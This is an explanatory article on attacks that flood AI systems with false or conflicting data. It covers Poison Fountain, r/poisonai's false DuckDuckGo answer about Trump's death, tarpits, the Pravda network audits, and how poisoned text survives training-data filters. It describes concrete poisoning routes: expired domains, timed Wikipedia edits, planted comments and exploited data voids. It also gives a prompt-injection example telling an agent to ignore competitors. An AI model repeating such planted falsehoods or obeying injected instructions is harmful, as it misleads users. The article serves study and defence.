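# "Scorched earth" information attacks: flooding AI systems with false or conflicting data

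## What a scorched earth information attack is

In a "scorched earth" information attack, an attacker deliberately feeds an AI system false or conflicting information to make the system unreliable or distrusted. Unlike most disinformation, the attack can succeed without anyone believing a particular falsehood.

A steering attack, unlike a scorched earth attack, uses false information to make an AI system repeat one chosen claim or favour one chosen party. In an invented example, a government sets 30 June as the last day to apply for flood relief, and people ask a chatbot for the date. An attacker puts up several hundred web pages that all give 31 July. If the chatbot repeats that date, applicants turn up a month late, as the attacker intended.

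In the second version, which is the scorched earth attack, the same number of pages give ten different false dates between May and September. The chatbot may answer 12 May in the morning and 3 August in the afternoon, list several dates and advise the user to ring the ministry, decline to answer, or even give the correct date, 30 June. Any of these suits the attacker, because a user who has seen the other dates has no reason to rely on the right one. If the chatbot picked at random among the ten false dates and the true one, it would be right one time in eleven, and the user would learn no more from its answer than from a list of all eleven dates.

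The phrase comes from war, where a retreating army burns crops and stores so that its enemy cannot use them. It has no known originator and appears not to be a standard technical name in AI security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes, has no glossary entry for it. Examples of the practice are easier to find. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that wants to make future models less useful by feeding them corrupted material. Organised efforts include Poison Fountain, which offers junk text to AI crawlers, and the Pravda network of pro-Russian news sites, which is closer to steering what models say than to making them less useful.

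### How information reaches a model

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from text to predict what comes next. The model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages at which data enters such a system, each of which is a possible entry point for an attacker.

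In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers an enormous body of text, much of it from the open web, and the model learns by predicting it piece by piece. Nobody could read all of this text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, to make the best use of the computing power spent on it. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, and then on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. These collections are far smaller, and the developer usually produces them or supervises the people who do.

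The weights normally stay fixed after that, so newer information has to reach the model while the system is in use. With retrieval, software searches the web or private documents when a user asks a question, then gives the model the results to answer from. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks in several steps with tools such as a browser, may also keep a memory of notes from earlier tasks. Some systems also take live feeds, such as prices, sensor readings or incident reports.

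How soon false data takes effect and how long it lasts depend on where it enters the system. A false page about the flood-relief deadline affects a model's weights only if a crawler collects it, the developer's filters let it through, and the developer then trains a model on it. That can take months, but the damage then lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model. The same page can reach a retrieval system on the day a search engine indexes it, and its effect ends when someone takes it down. A false note in an agent's memory takes effect immediately and persists, but it affects only the people who use that agent.

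He and colleagues doubt that attackers have as much access as most experiments assume. Developers clean crawled text before training on it, and companies guard the document stores that their internal assistants search. Later training can also dilute earlier poisoning, so poisoned example answers may lose their effect once the developer trains the model on human preferences. The objection is strong for private data but weaker for the open web, where anyone can publish. He and colleagues themselves name web crawling and agent memory as realistic openings.

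### Three aims and a conflict

An attacker can try to make a system's answers less accurate, make them inconsistent, or discredit the system with its users. These effects often occur together, but they can also occur separately. If the correct date is 30 June, a chatbot that always answers 31 July is consistent but always wrong, while one that answers 30 June six times in ten and gives various other dates the rest of the time is far more accurate but inconsistent. A user could ask the second chatbot ten times and take the most common answer, but hardly anybody does that. A system might also lose users over a few embarrassing answers that barely change its average accuracy, or keep them while its answers get worse, if people seldom check.

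Degradation, erratic behaviour and loss of trust therefore need different tests. Testers can measure degradation by scoring answers against known facts. They can find erratic behaviour by asking the same question many times or in different words. They can detect loss of trust only by studying whether people believe the answers, check them, or stop asking.

The aims also conflict over publicity. An attacker who wants to spoil a system's usefulness does best if the developer doesn't notice the bad answers, because a developer who notices can block the sources, clean the data or go back to an earlier model. But destroying trust in the system requires people to see its errors.

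*Sorry* (Trowbridge, Westbrook and Sharevski, 2018) is a proposal about software that quietly changes words in a victim's browser. An ordinary deceiver using it can make only small changes, because the illusion fails if the victim grows too suspicious. An attacker who aims to damage trust wants the victim to become suspicious.

The best outcome for the attacker is that users see the errors but the developer cannot trace them. An attacker can also weaken users' trust in a chatbot by publicly claiming to have poisoned it, even if they haven't, because users who cannot check its answers cannot check that claim either. Such a claim is therefore weak evidence that the model has been damaged.

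### Neighbouring attacks, and one kind of accident

Steering and scorched earth attacks can use the same tools, but a scorched earth attack needs people to lose trust in the model, while steering needs them to keep it. A propagandist gains little when a chatbot repeats the chosen claim to users who no longer trust the chatbot. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) describes examples of steering, in which state-backed influence campaigns and commercial content farms try to shape what models present as fact. The published pages alone may not reveal which attack is under way, because a steering campaign that only half succeeds also leaves the system with conflicting accounts.

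A backdoor is a learned misbehaviour that appears only when a certain phrase or pattern, the trigger, is present. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists "clean performance" among the measures of a successful attack, meaning that the poisoned model should behave almost exactly like an unpoisoned one on ordinary inputs, so that nobody becomes suspicious. A scorched earth attacker wants the model to perform worse on ordinary inputs. Evidence about backdoors therefore applies only partly to scorched earth attacks, because the amount of data needed to plant a backdoor may differ from the amount needed to lower a model's general quality.

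Fendley and colleagues also find the field's vocabulary inconsistent. The usual division into targeted and untargeted attacks comes from image classifiers, where an untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives an image any wrong label. A language model has no fixed list of labels, and its answer can be partly right, with the correct date but the wrong ministry, so it is less clear when an attack has succeeded.

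In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides a command in a web page or email, and a model that reads it may obey it as though it came from the user. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) distinguishes this from attacks that contain only false or misleading information. In its examples, a website can give a ticket-buying agent an instruction to ignore cheaper competitors, or it can falsely promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. Software that looks for hidden commands will miss the false promise, and true and false claims generally look alike on the surface.

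Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 invented scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document and an agent had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. Without protection, the models passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the attacks, so false content could get through without any command attached. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and each judged only one document per scenario, so the test did not measure the effect of ten sources that contradict one another.

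In a traffic overload, or denial of service, attack, the attacker sends so many requests, or requests that use so many resources, that the service slows or stops. The attack involves no false information, and the service normally recovers when the requests stop. A chatbot under a scorched earth attack, by contrast, may still answer every question promptly.

Models can also get worse without an attacker. Training on text that earlier models wrote can reduce accuracy and variety over successive generations, an effect called model collapse. Vassilev and colleagues exclude non-adversarial failures, such as plain inaccuracy, from their taxonomy. Attacks and accidental failures can look the same from outside, so a drop in quality alone does not show that anyone caused it on purpose.

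### Precedents in information warfare

Military theorists had a place for this kind of attack before language models existed. Kopp (2000), in *A Fundamental Paradigm of Infowar*, sorted information warfare into four basic strategies, and Kopp (2002), in *Shannon, Hypergames and Information Warfare*, tied them to Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. In Shannon's model a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, and noise in the channel interferes. The most information that the channel can carry is

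C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is capacity in bits per second, B is bandwidth in hertz, S is signal power and N is noise power. (Kopp leaves out the 1, which makes little difference when the signal is strong.) When signal and noise are equally strong, each hertz of bandwidth carries one bit per second. When the noise is ten times stronger, it carries about 0.14. The formula has no term for what the noise means.

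Kopp's first strategy, denial of information, makes a signal so similar to noise that the receiver cannot pick it out, which is how a stealth aircraft evades radar. Deception inserts a false signal that passes for real. Disruption injects so much noise that the receiver cannot recover the message, or destroys the receiver. Subversion inserts information that triggers a self-destructive process in the opponent's system.

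Steering corresponds to deception, and prompt injection resembles subversion. The ten false dates are mainly disruption and partly denial, because the one true page no longer stands out. Kopp notes that the strategies can be combined. The idea of targeting reliability itself has a precedent in the *Journal of Information Warfare* abstract *Strategic Information Warfare*, which describes the strategic goal as destroying or defending the reliability of communication networks.

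Kopp adds that disruption, unlike denial, can reveal the attacker's intent and possibly identity. A radar operator who sees a screen full of static knows that something is wrong, but a chatbot that has read ten conflicting pages can still confidently give one date, which weakens the comparison with AI. Web pages also aren't random noise, and there is no unit for the signal power of a fact. The theory helps classify the attack but cannot be used to predict how many false pages would be enough.

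A later precedent concerns human audiences. In *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Paul and Matthews (2016) describe Russian propaganda as rapid, high in volume, spread over many channels and indifferent to the truth. Propagandists who do not care whether a story is true have little reason to make it consistent with earlier ones, so the firehose partly resembles the ten dates. However, Paul said in RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* that the campaign supported Russia's agenda in Ukraine and Syria, so it promoted particular conclusions as well as confusion.

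### Indiscriminate poisoning and the two meanings of "availability"

Data poisoning means putting harmful material into the data from which a model learns. When the purpose is to lower the model's performance in general, the clearest name is indiscriminate poisoning, but much of the security literature calls it an availability attack. This is confusing because computer security already used "availability" to mean that authorised users can access the information, as Trowbridge and colleagues define it. In the machine-learning sense, a model can be running normally and still count as unavailable because its output is too poor to use.

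Vassilev and colleagues put both meanings under one heading, availability. For predictive systems, which classify or score things, this category includes energy-latency attacks, which slow a model down and increase its power consumption. It also includes poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs to prevent its use. One early example they give is an attack that researchers designed in 2008, in which spam emails contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these emails began to block genuine messages. The attack didn't target any particular message, and people switch off a filter that blocks real mail.

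Attacks of this type are usually detectable, according to Vassilev and colleagues, because they cause a large drop in standard measures such as accuracy. Such a drop is easier to notice in a spam filter, which does one task and has a fixed test, than in a chatbot, whose developer may never test its answers about flood relief.

The taxonomy covers generative systems, which write text or make images, less neatly. Its index lists data poisoning as an availability violation, but its passage on poisoning these systems describes only backdoors and attacks on particular queries. The availability attacks it describes against systems that read outside documents all rely on injected instructions, such as an order to finish a long task before answering or to stop using the search tool. It classes poisoning a document store as an integrity attack, one that makes a system produce the output the attacker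 wants. The taxonomy therefore covers ten false dates that enter through training data, though only thinly. If the dates arrive through retrieval, with no hidden instruction and no answer the attacker prefers, neither availability nor integrity fits them well.

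## Who floods AI systems, and what they have achieved

Opponents of AI, website owners and governments have all deliberately put false or worthless text where AI systems will read it. Only the opponents of AI have openly set out to ruin the systems. Website owners mostly want to drive crawlers away, and governments want to steer chatbots into repeating their version of events. In nearly all the documented successes, a chatbot or search engine gave a wrong answer based on pages it had just retrieved. There appears to be no public evidence that any campaign has made a commercial model worse overall.

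### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which anonymous organisers launched in January 2026, fits the definition of a scorched earth attack better than any other known campaign. According to Futurism, the organisers write on their website that they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One insider told the technology site The Register that the technology had spread worldwide and could no longer be stopped, and that only "weapons" were left. The insider also said that the members work for major American AI companies, but outsiders cannot check this claim while the members stay anonymous.

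The organisers supply a practically endless stream of computer code with logic errors and other bugs, and ask site owners to hide links to it in their pages so that AI crawlers collect it. One sample looks like an ordinary program for satellite calculations, but it gives the Earth's mean radius as 7,381 km, about 1,000 km too much, and subtracts the satellite's altitude instead of adding it. The organisers want to make models less reliable in general, not to spread any particular false claim.

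The project's Reddit community wants to serve crawlers one terabyte of poisoned text a day by the end of 2026. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 250 billion tokens a day, so in 44 days the project would serve 11 trillion tokens, as many as one large model may need for training. Models may learn from less than this, because crawlers may fetch the same material repeatedly and developers may discard it. Researchers at the German security centre CISPA have measured what such tools produce, but it is unknown how much of it any commercial model has learned from.

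atomic128, in *Poison Fountain*, brought the project to Hacker News, a forum for programmers, where many commenters expected it to fail. They argued that large developers have whole divisions for data quality and train small models to predict whether new data will help. A developer whose data gets worse can return to an older copy, and can use the published poison to practise filtering. One commenter replied that a rat able to reject every poison would starve, meaning that a filter strict enough to catch all the bad data will throw out good data too. Neither side offered measurements.

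### The Reddit group and the president's death

A second group of AI opponents has had a small success. Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai, founded in January 2026, post absurd stories and reply to one another as if the stories were true. The group had about 45,000 subscribers in June. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* cites a supposed ruling by the US food regulator that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup. Another favourite story was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. In a later version, Vance bit Donald Trump before dying, and Trump died on 7 June.

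On 25 June news sites reported that Search Assist, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo, was presenting Trump's death as fact. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the summary cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) reports that a fake news site, which appeared to run largely on AI, had published a story taken from the Reddit posts. The claim therefore appeared both on a forum and on what looked like a local broadcaster's site, although both versions came from the same joke.

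The attack reached only the retrieved pages. *When the Internet Lies to AI* (Ferdinand, 2026) points out that nothing suggests any change to a model's weights. DuckDuckGo's AI tools use models built by Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*), and the company could correct the answer without anyone retraining them. The wording of the question may also have helped produce the false answer. A published screenshot shows the query "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes the death and matches hardly any reliable page. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) reports that the summary also appeared when users asked whether the president was dead, which would be more serious.

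No report gives the date the false answer first appeared. It presumably appeared after the supposed death on 7 June and was gone by about 26 June, so it lasted less than three weeks and possibly only a few days. DuckDuckGo fixed the result and promised further updates, saying that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist.

This was a steering attack in form, because the group pushed one chosen claim, but its purpose was closer to scorched earth. The story served the group best if readers saw at once that it was ridiculous and blamed the AI, so nobody had to believe that Trump was dead. But its absurdity also brought press coverage, and DuckDuckGo fixed the answer. A dull falsehood, such as a wrong opening time, might have lasted much longer but would not have embarrassed anyone.

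Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that attackers don't need much influence over a topic, or many publications on it, to change what an AI says. Reddit responded that its recent measures were blocking 23 million spam views a day and had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. The group still had 46,000 followers in August.

### Why site owners build tarpits

A crawler tarpit is software that traps web crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. A developer who goes by Aaron created the best-known one, Nepenthes, after crawlers had hit Aaron's site about 30 million times. Site owners can list the pages crawlers should avoid in a file called robots.txt, but nothing forces a crawler to obey it. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* reported that Aaron wanted crawlers to face consequences for ignoring the file.

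Cost is a large part of the motive. A crawler in the maze uses bandwidth and computing power that its owner pays for, and it collects nothing of value. *Webmaster! It's time to serve slop to AI crawlers* (2026), by another site owner, describes waves of pointless requests from Meta's and Anthropic's crawlers in a single week and finds that most bots ignore robots.txt.

Tarpits therefore only partly fit the definition of a scorched earth attack. An owner who wants lower bandwidth bills succeeds once the crawler gives up, whatever happens to the model. If the maze contains text meant to spoil training, the owner is also attempting indiscriminate poisoning, and many owners probably want both. Critics object that the maze wastes electricity. Aaron replied that AI companies will "boil the planet" with or without it.

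### Poisoning as protest

People who defend poisoning as protest argue first that AI companies took text, code and pictures from people who had not agreed and were not paid. A commenter on Hacker News compared poison to copy protection, because companies that pay get the real data and those that steal get a spoiled version. Aaron hoped that resistance would push companies to ask permission or pay. Those who consider AI dangerous add that making models worse, even for a while, gives people time to organise against it. Some also welcome the loss of trust in AI. When one commenter worried that people could die after asking a chatbot for medical advice, another replied that relying on it was already unsafe.

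John Rawls's influential definition describes civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or policies. Data poisoning fits this definition poorly, because serving nonsense from one's own website may not break any law, and Poison Fountain's organisers publish their aims but hide their names. Their method also works only where developers fail to recognise the poison. This makes poisoning closer to sabotage, which is not always wrong but needs a stronger justification than civil disobedience, because the people it harms get no warning.

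The main objection concerns those people. TechRadar argues that the greater danger lies in the AI systems of hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often depend on narrower data and have fewer security checks than the big chatbots. Narrow data can also protect them, since a hospital's private records don't include joke posts from Reddit. The argument is stronger for small developers who train on public web archives and cannot afford elaborate filters. If poisoned data gets into their models but not into those of the richest companies, it strengthens the companies that the protesters most dislike, as another Hacker News commenter feared.

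False data planted for AI systems also stays online, where it can mislead people. The fake site WKNA49 fooled a journalist at Tom's Guide, whose article explaining the DuckDuckGo error described the site as an official news channel. Much of the embarrassment fell on DuckDuckGo, which had been gaining users that year as an alternative to Google's AI-filled search.

These arguments do not apply equally to every kind of poisoning. A tarpit behind a clear robots.txt notice is the easiest to justify, because it mainly reaches crawlers that ignored the notice. False reports of a death on a public forum reach everybody. Poison Fountain falls between the two. Its text is meant for crawlers, but the faults in it, if they survive filtering, would end up in the programs of people who had no part in the scraping.

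### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a Moscow-based group of about 150 pro-Kremlin news sites. The sites write nothing original and republish claims from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and similar outlets. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), an editor at the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, puts the network's output at tens of thousands of articles a week.

Several analysts believe that the network publishes mainly for machines to read. In *Pravda in the pipeline*, the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls this almost certain and points out that the English-language site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, making the whole site easy to copy. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, the pro-Kremlin propagandist John Mark Dougan said that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide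 AI". This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because any publisher that wants search traffic offers such a directory, and Sadeghi does not say that Dougan runs the network.

The network is a steering campaign whoever its readers are, because it promotes the Kremlin's version of events. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a more recent steering campaign. The Israeli government paid an advertising firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts, and the firm set up a website for a fake American think tank. In nine days the site published about a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words. None of the reports named an author, and 73 of them appeared within two days. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the operation's effect on chatbots.

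### Two audits of the same network

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network and found that they repeated the claims in 33% of answers. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found a rate of 5% (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). They concluded that there was little evidence of successful "grooming", the usual name for flooding the web to steer language models.

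The choice of questions explains part of the difference. NewsGuard draws on a private database of false claims, and its analysts question the chatbots while posing as, for example, a voter or a worried parent. Durner noticed in *Poisoning training data* that NewsGuard seemed to have published only 5 of its 15 questions. One was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that the ban happened. Another was whether fighters of the Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, which leaves the answer open. Because the questions were about the network's own stories, the 33% figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda.

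Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of choosing obscure questions designed to get round safety filters, and of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. But Sadeghi writes that the chatbots repeated the claims "as fact". Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the full questions and scoring rules. NewsGuard also sells AI companies a product that protects against such claims, which gives it an interest in reporting a high figure.

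For their own test, Alyukov and colleagues used 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard, three covered broad claims that the press had widely debunked, and five closely followed Pravda stories, with names, figures or places too obscure for anyone to have debunked. The researchers wrote the last eight themselves. On 22 April 2025 they entered each prompt in English into ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers (1%) used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

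The citations were very unevenly spread:

| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| 5 from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| 5 on obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| 3 on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, subjects with so little reliable text that a few false pages can dominate. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites should have turned up in answers to every kind of prompt. The propaganda would get through only if a user asked a very specific question about a neglected subject and the chatbot's safeguards also failed.

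A single false web page can change AI answers when it fills a data void, a subject that no other page covers. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a page that ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters and put the journalist first. Within 24 hours Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, though Claude was not.

But a data void doesn't rule out a deliberate attack, because an attacker can look for a void or, as Alyukov and colleagues themselves mention, create one. Sadeghi gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot whom Russian state media invented and then reported killed in Ukraine in January 2025. Before that, the name had belonged online to an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America, so a search found little except the false story, and several chatbots repeated it. A propagandist who knew about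 data voids would produce the same pattern as in the table. The table is good evidence that flooding fails on well-covered subjects, but not that nobody is flooding the others.

Another gap in the test is that citations show only which pages a chatbot retrieved. A model that learned a false claim in training can repeat it without citing anything. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, so retrieval of Pravda pages cannot explain most of the false answers. They might come from training, other websites or ordinary error, and the audit was not designed to tell these apart. Gemini was also the least consistent. Its answers to the same prompt differed on whether they supported the false claim 17% of the time, compared with 3–4% for the other three chatbots.

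Timing and language may have mattered too. The second audit followed weeks of publicity about the first. By May, when NewsGuard tested again, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the stories, citing other unreliable Russian sources instead. Sadeghi also reports tests by The Times of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, languages that an English-only audit leaves out.

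The two sides agree on well-covered subjects. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, every chatbot except the Chinese DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. In the spring of 2025, the risk was probably far below 33% for a user who asked in English about major news. It was much higher for someone who had come across one of the network's obscure stories and wanted to check it, which is a common reason to ask a chatbot. Newer versions of every chatbot in the second audit have since been released, so neither percentage describes current systems.

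In the second audit, 30 answers cited Pravda sites without supporting the false claim. About a third of these presented the sites as part of a body of "conflicting reports". The steering failed in those cases, but the user learned only that sources disagree, which is all a scorched earth attacker would have wanted.

### Propaganda in the training archives

In April 2026 DFRLab published an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as a source of training data. The audit looked for an effect on training, which a test of citations cannot detect. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site, and a year later it held about 40,000. Each monthly release of the archive contains roughly two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in a single release, they would make up only one page in 50,000. Their share could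 be much larger among pages on a subject that few others write about.

To test whether such pages reach a model's weights, the DFRLab researchers gave Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of a known article and checked whether it could produce the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. It could not reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages, so being archived does not guarantee that a page reaches the model's weights.

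Web design also affected which text Common Crawl archived. Many sites in Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the archive has only empty copies of those pages. Press releases on the same sites loaded without the script, and the model reproduced one of them almost verbatim.

DFRLab concludes that training data has "already been compromised". This is fair for RT in the sense that one model memorised a propaganda article. The claim is too strong for the Pravda network, which published most of its articles after the model's knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so the researchers could not test for them. Memorising an article also doesn't mean a model will present it as true, since it may be able to recite the text and still call it false when a user asks.

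### Sabotage between rivals

States and companies that compete in AI have a reason to sabotage each other's systems. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any state close to a decisive lead in AI should expect sabotage from its rivals, a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They describe an escalation that begins with spying and moves on to covert sabotage, in which insiders might tamper with training data or weights, or hackers might quietly disrupt training so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, rivals would turn to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centres.

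Covert degradation of this kind would be a scorched earth attack through the training data, but it would not require flooding. Someone with access to a developer's systems can alter the data directly, without relying on a crawler to pick up a web page.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of one state or AI company attacking another in this way. In a known case of sabotage by an insider, the Chinese company ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of its models. Companies do publish material to influence what chatbots recommend, and Fordyce told Gray that the difference between poisoning and a brand campaign may depend on one's point of view, but such campaigns try to steer chatbots' answers rather than degrade them. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that rivals don't attack each other this way, since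 a successful attack would look like a training run that had gone badly.

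## How false material gets into training data

Developers turn crawled pages into training data by extracting the text, filtering it and removing duplicates. These steps discard most of what crawlers collect, but they assess features such as length, language and style, and do not check whether a page's claims are true. If one page gives 30 June as the deadline for flood relief and a similar page gives 31 July, both have about the same chance of ending up in the training data.

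### What each stage checks

Crawlers collect pages by following links, without assessing their claims. In June 2026 Common Crawl gathered 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts in just over two weeks, as Foppiano, Paris and Çelikkanat reported in *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About 479 million of the addresses were new to the archive, so a page does not need a long history to be included.

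Reliable publishers are more likely than unreliable ones to block AI crawlers, which skews the pages open to crawlers toward unreliable sources. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among those that had a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, 23% of the reputable sites had done so. These figures count sites, not pages or words, so they do not show how much misinformation ends up in a training set. Developers can also license articles from publishers that block their crawlers. The imbalance matters most for subjects that few sites cover. For example, if only one local newspaper reported a deadline correctly and it bars AI crawlers, the crawlers may find only false dates.

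A crawled page arrives as HTML, code that mixes the text with menus, hidden elements and layout instructions, and software called an extractor has to pick out the text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes a common extractor, jusText, which divides a page into blocks and judges each by features such as its length, its share of links and its share of very common words. It generally drops tables, so it could lose a ministry's table of deadlines and keep a paragraph that gives a false date. Li and colleagues ran three popular extractors on the same pages, then applied the same filters to the results. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filters did so with more than one extractor. The choice of extractor therefore partly determines which pages a model learns from, regardless of whether those pages are accurate.

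Fixed rules then remove most of the text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a language model whose developers also published their training data, lists rules against documents that are very short, very long or highly repetitive, or that have too few letters and digits. The rule-based steps removed 76% of the pool, and a filter for English removed another 2.5%. Filters based on web addresses, the only ones listed that depend on where a page came from, removed about 1%.

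Many developers next apply a quality classifier, a small model that scores each remaining document. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) explains that developers train the classifier to distinguish a small set of high-quality documents from ordinary crawled ones, then rank the whole pool by score and keep the top fraction. The score therefore measures how closely a document resembles the chosen examples. This selection can discard most of the data. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a public collection of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The collection's "educational" subset keeps 1.3 trillion.

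*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reports that classifiers that rate documents for educational value respond to style as well as substance, so the same information can pass or fail depending on its presentation. Part of the problem comes from the training examples, which a large language model had scored from 0 to 5 for educational value. On 100 documents that the researchers picked because the classifier's scores for them were unstable, human raters' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the language model's.

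Deduplication removes identical and nearly identical documents. It is the only stage that directly counters flooding, because it may reduce several hundred copies of a false page to one. But the software cannot determine which version is correct. If ten false pages copy a ministry's notice and change only the date, it may treat all eleven pages as duplicates and keep a false one.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

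Early researchers of web poisoning avoided filters by targeting sources already in a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined image collections that are distributed only as lists of web addresses and captions, so users must download the pictures themselves. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the collection later. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two collections with hundreds of millions of entries. They bought some of the expired domains, served no pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

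Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which gives developers regular snapshots of its articles. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before then preserves it. Because the snapshots followed a predictable schedule, they estimated that well-timed edits could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. Across the language editions they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits to test this, and they expected blocks and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

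Six of the image collections have since added cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let a user reject any file that has changed. This check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original fingerprints, mostly because of such changes. Three collections that appeared after the first version of the paper had no fingerprints. Carlini and colleagues advised Wikipedia to randomise the order of its snapshots or hold them back for review, but they do not report that it has done either.

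Wikipedia also makes up a smaller share of training data than it once did. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3. These figures are not exactly comparable, since one counts words and the other counts documents. Nearly all the rest of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, where neither remedy works well because there is no trusted original to compare a web page with and nobody reviews changes to the whole web.

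### HalfLife: the odds for a planted comment

An attacker does not need to own a website to put text on it, because many sites let visitors post comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, developed a method called HalfLife to estimate how often such text would reach a training corpus. It multiplies three probabilities:

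P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first term, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments in their own copies of the pages with planted ones, averaging 37.5 words, and ran an extractor, which kept 71.9%. Finally they applied the filters from Dolma 3. Of the pages with surviving comments, 28.8% passed the fixed rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier, which makes 5.5% overall. Deduplication removed no more. The result is

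0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

In a crawl of one million pages, about 34,000 would have comments, roughly 24,400 would still have them after extraction, and some 1,340 (0.13%) would reach the corpus. The paper's introduction gives the share as 0.15%. Pages with their natural comments survived filtering at a rate of 7.2%, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments.

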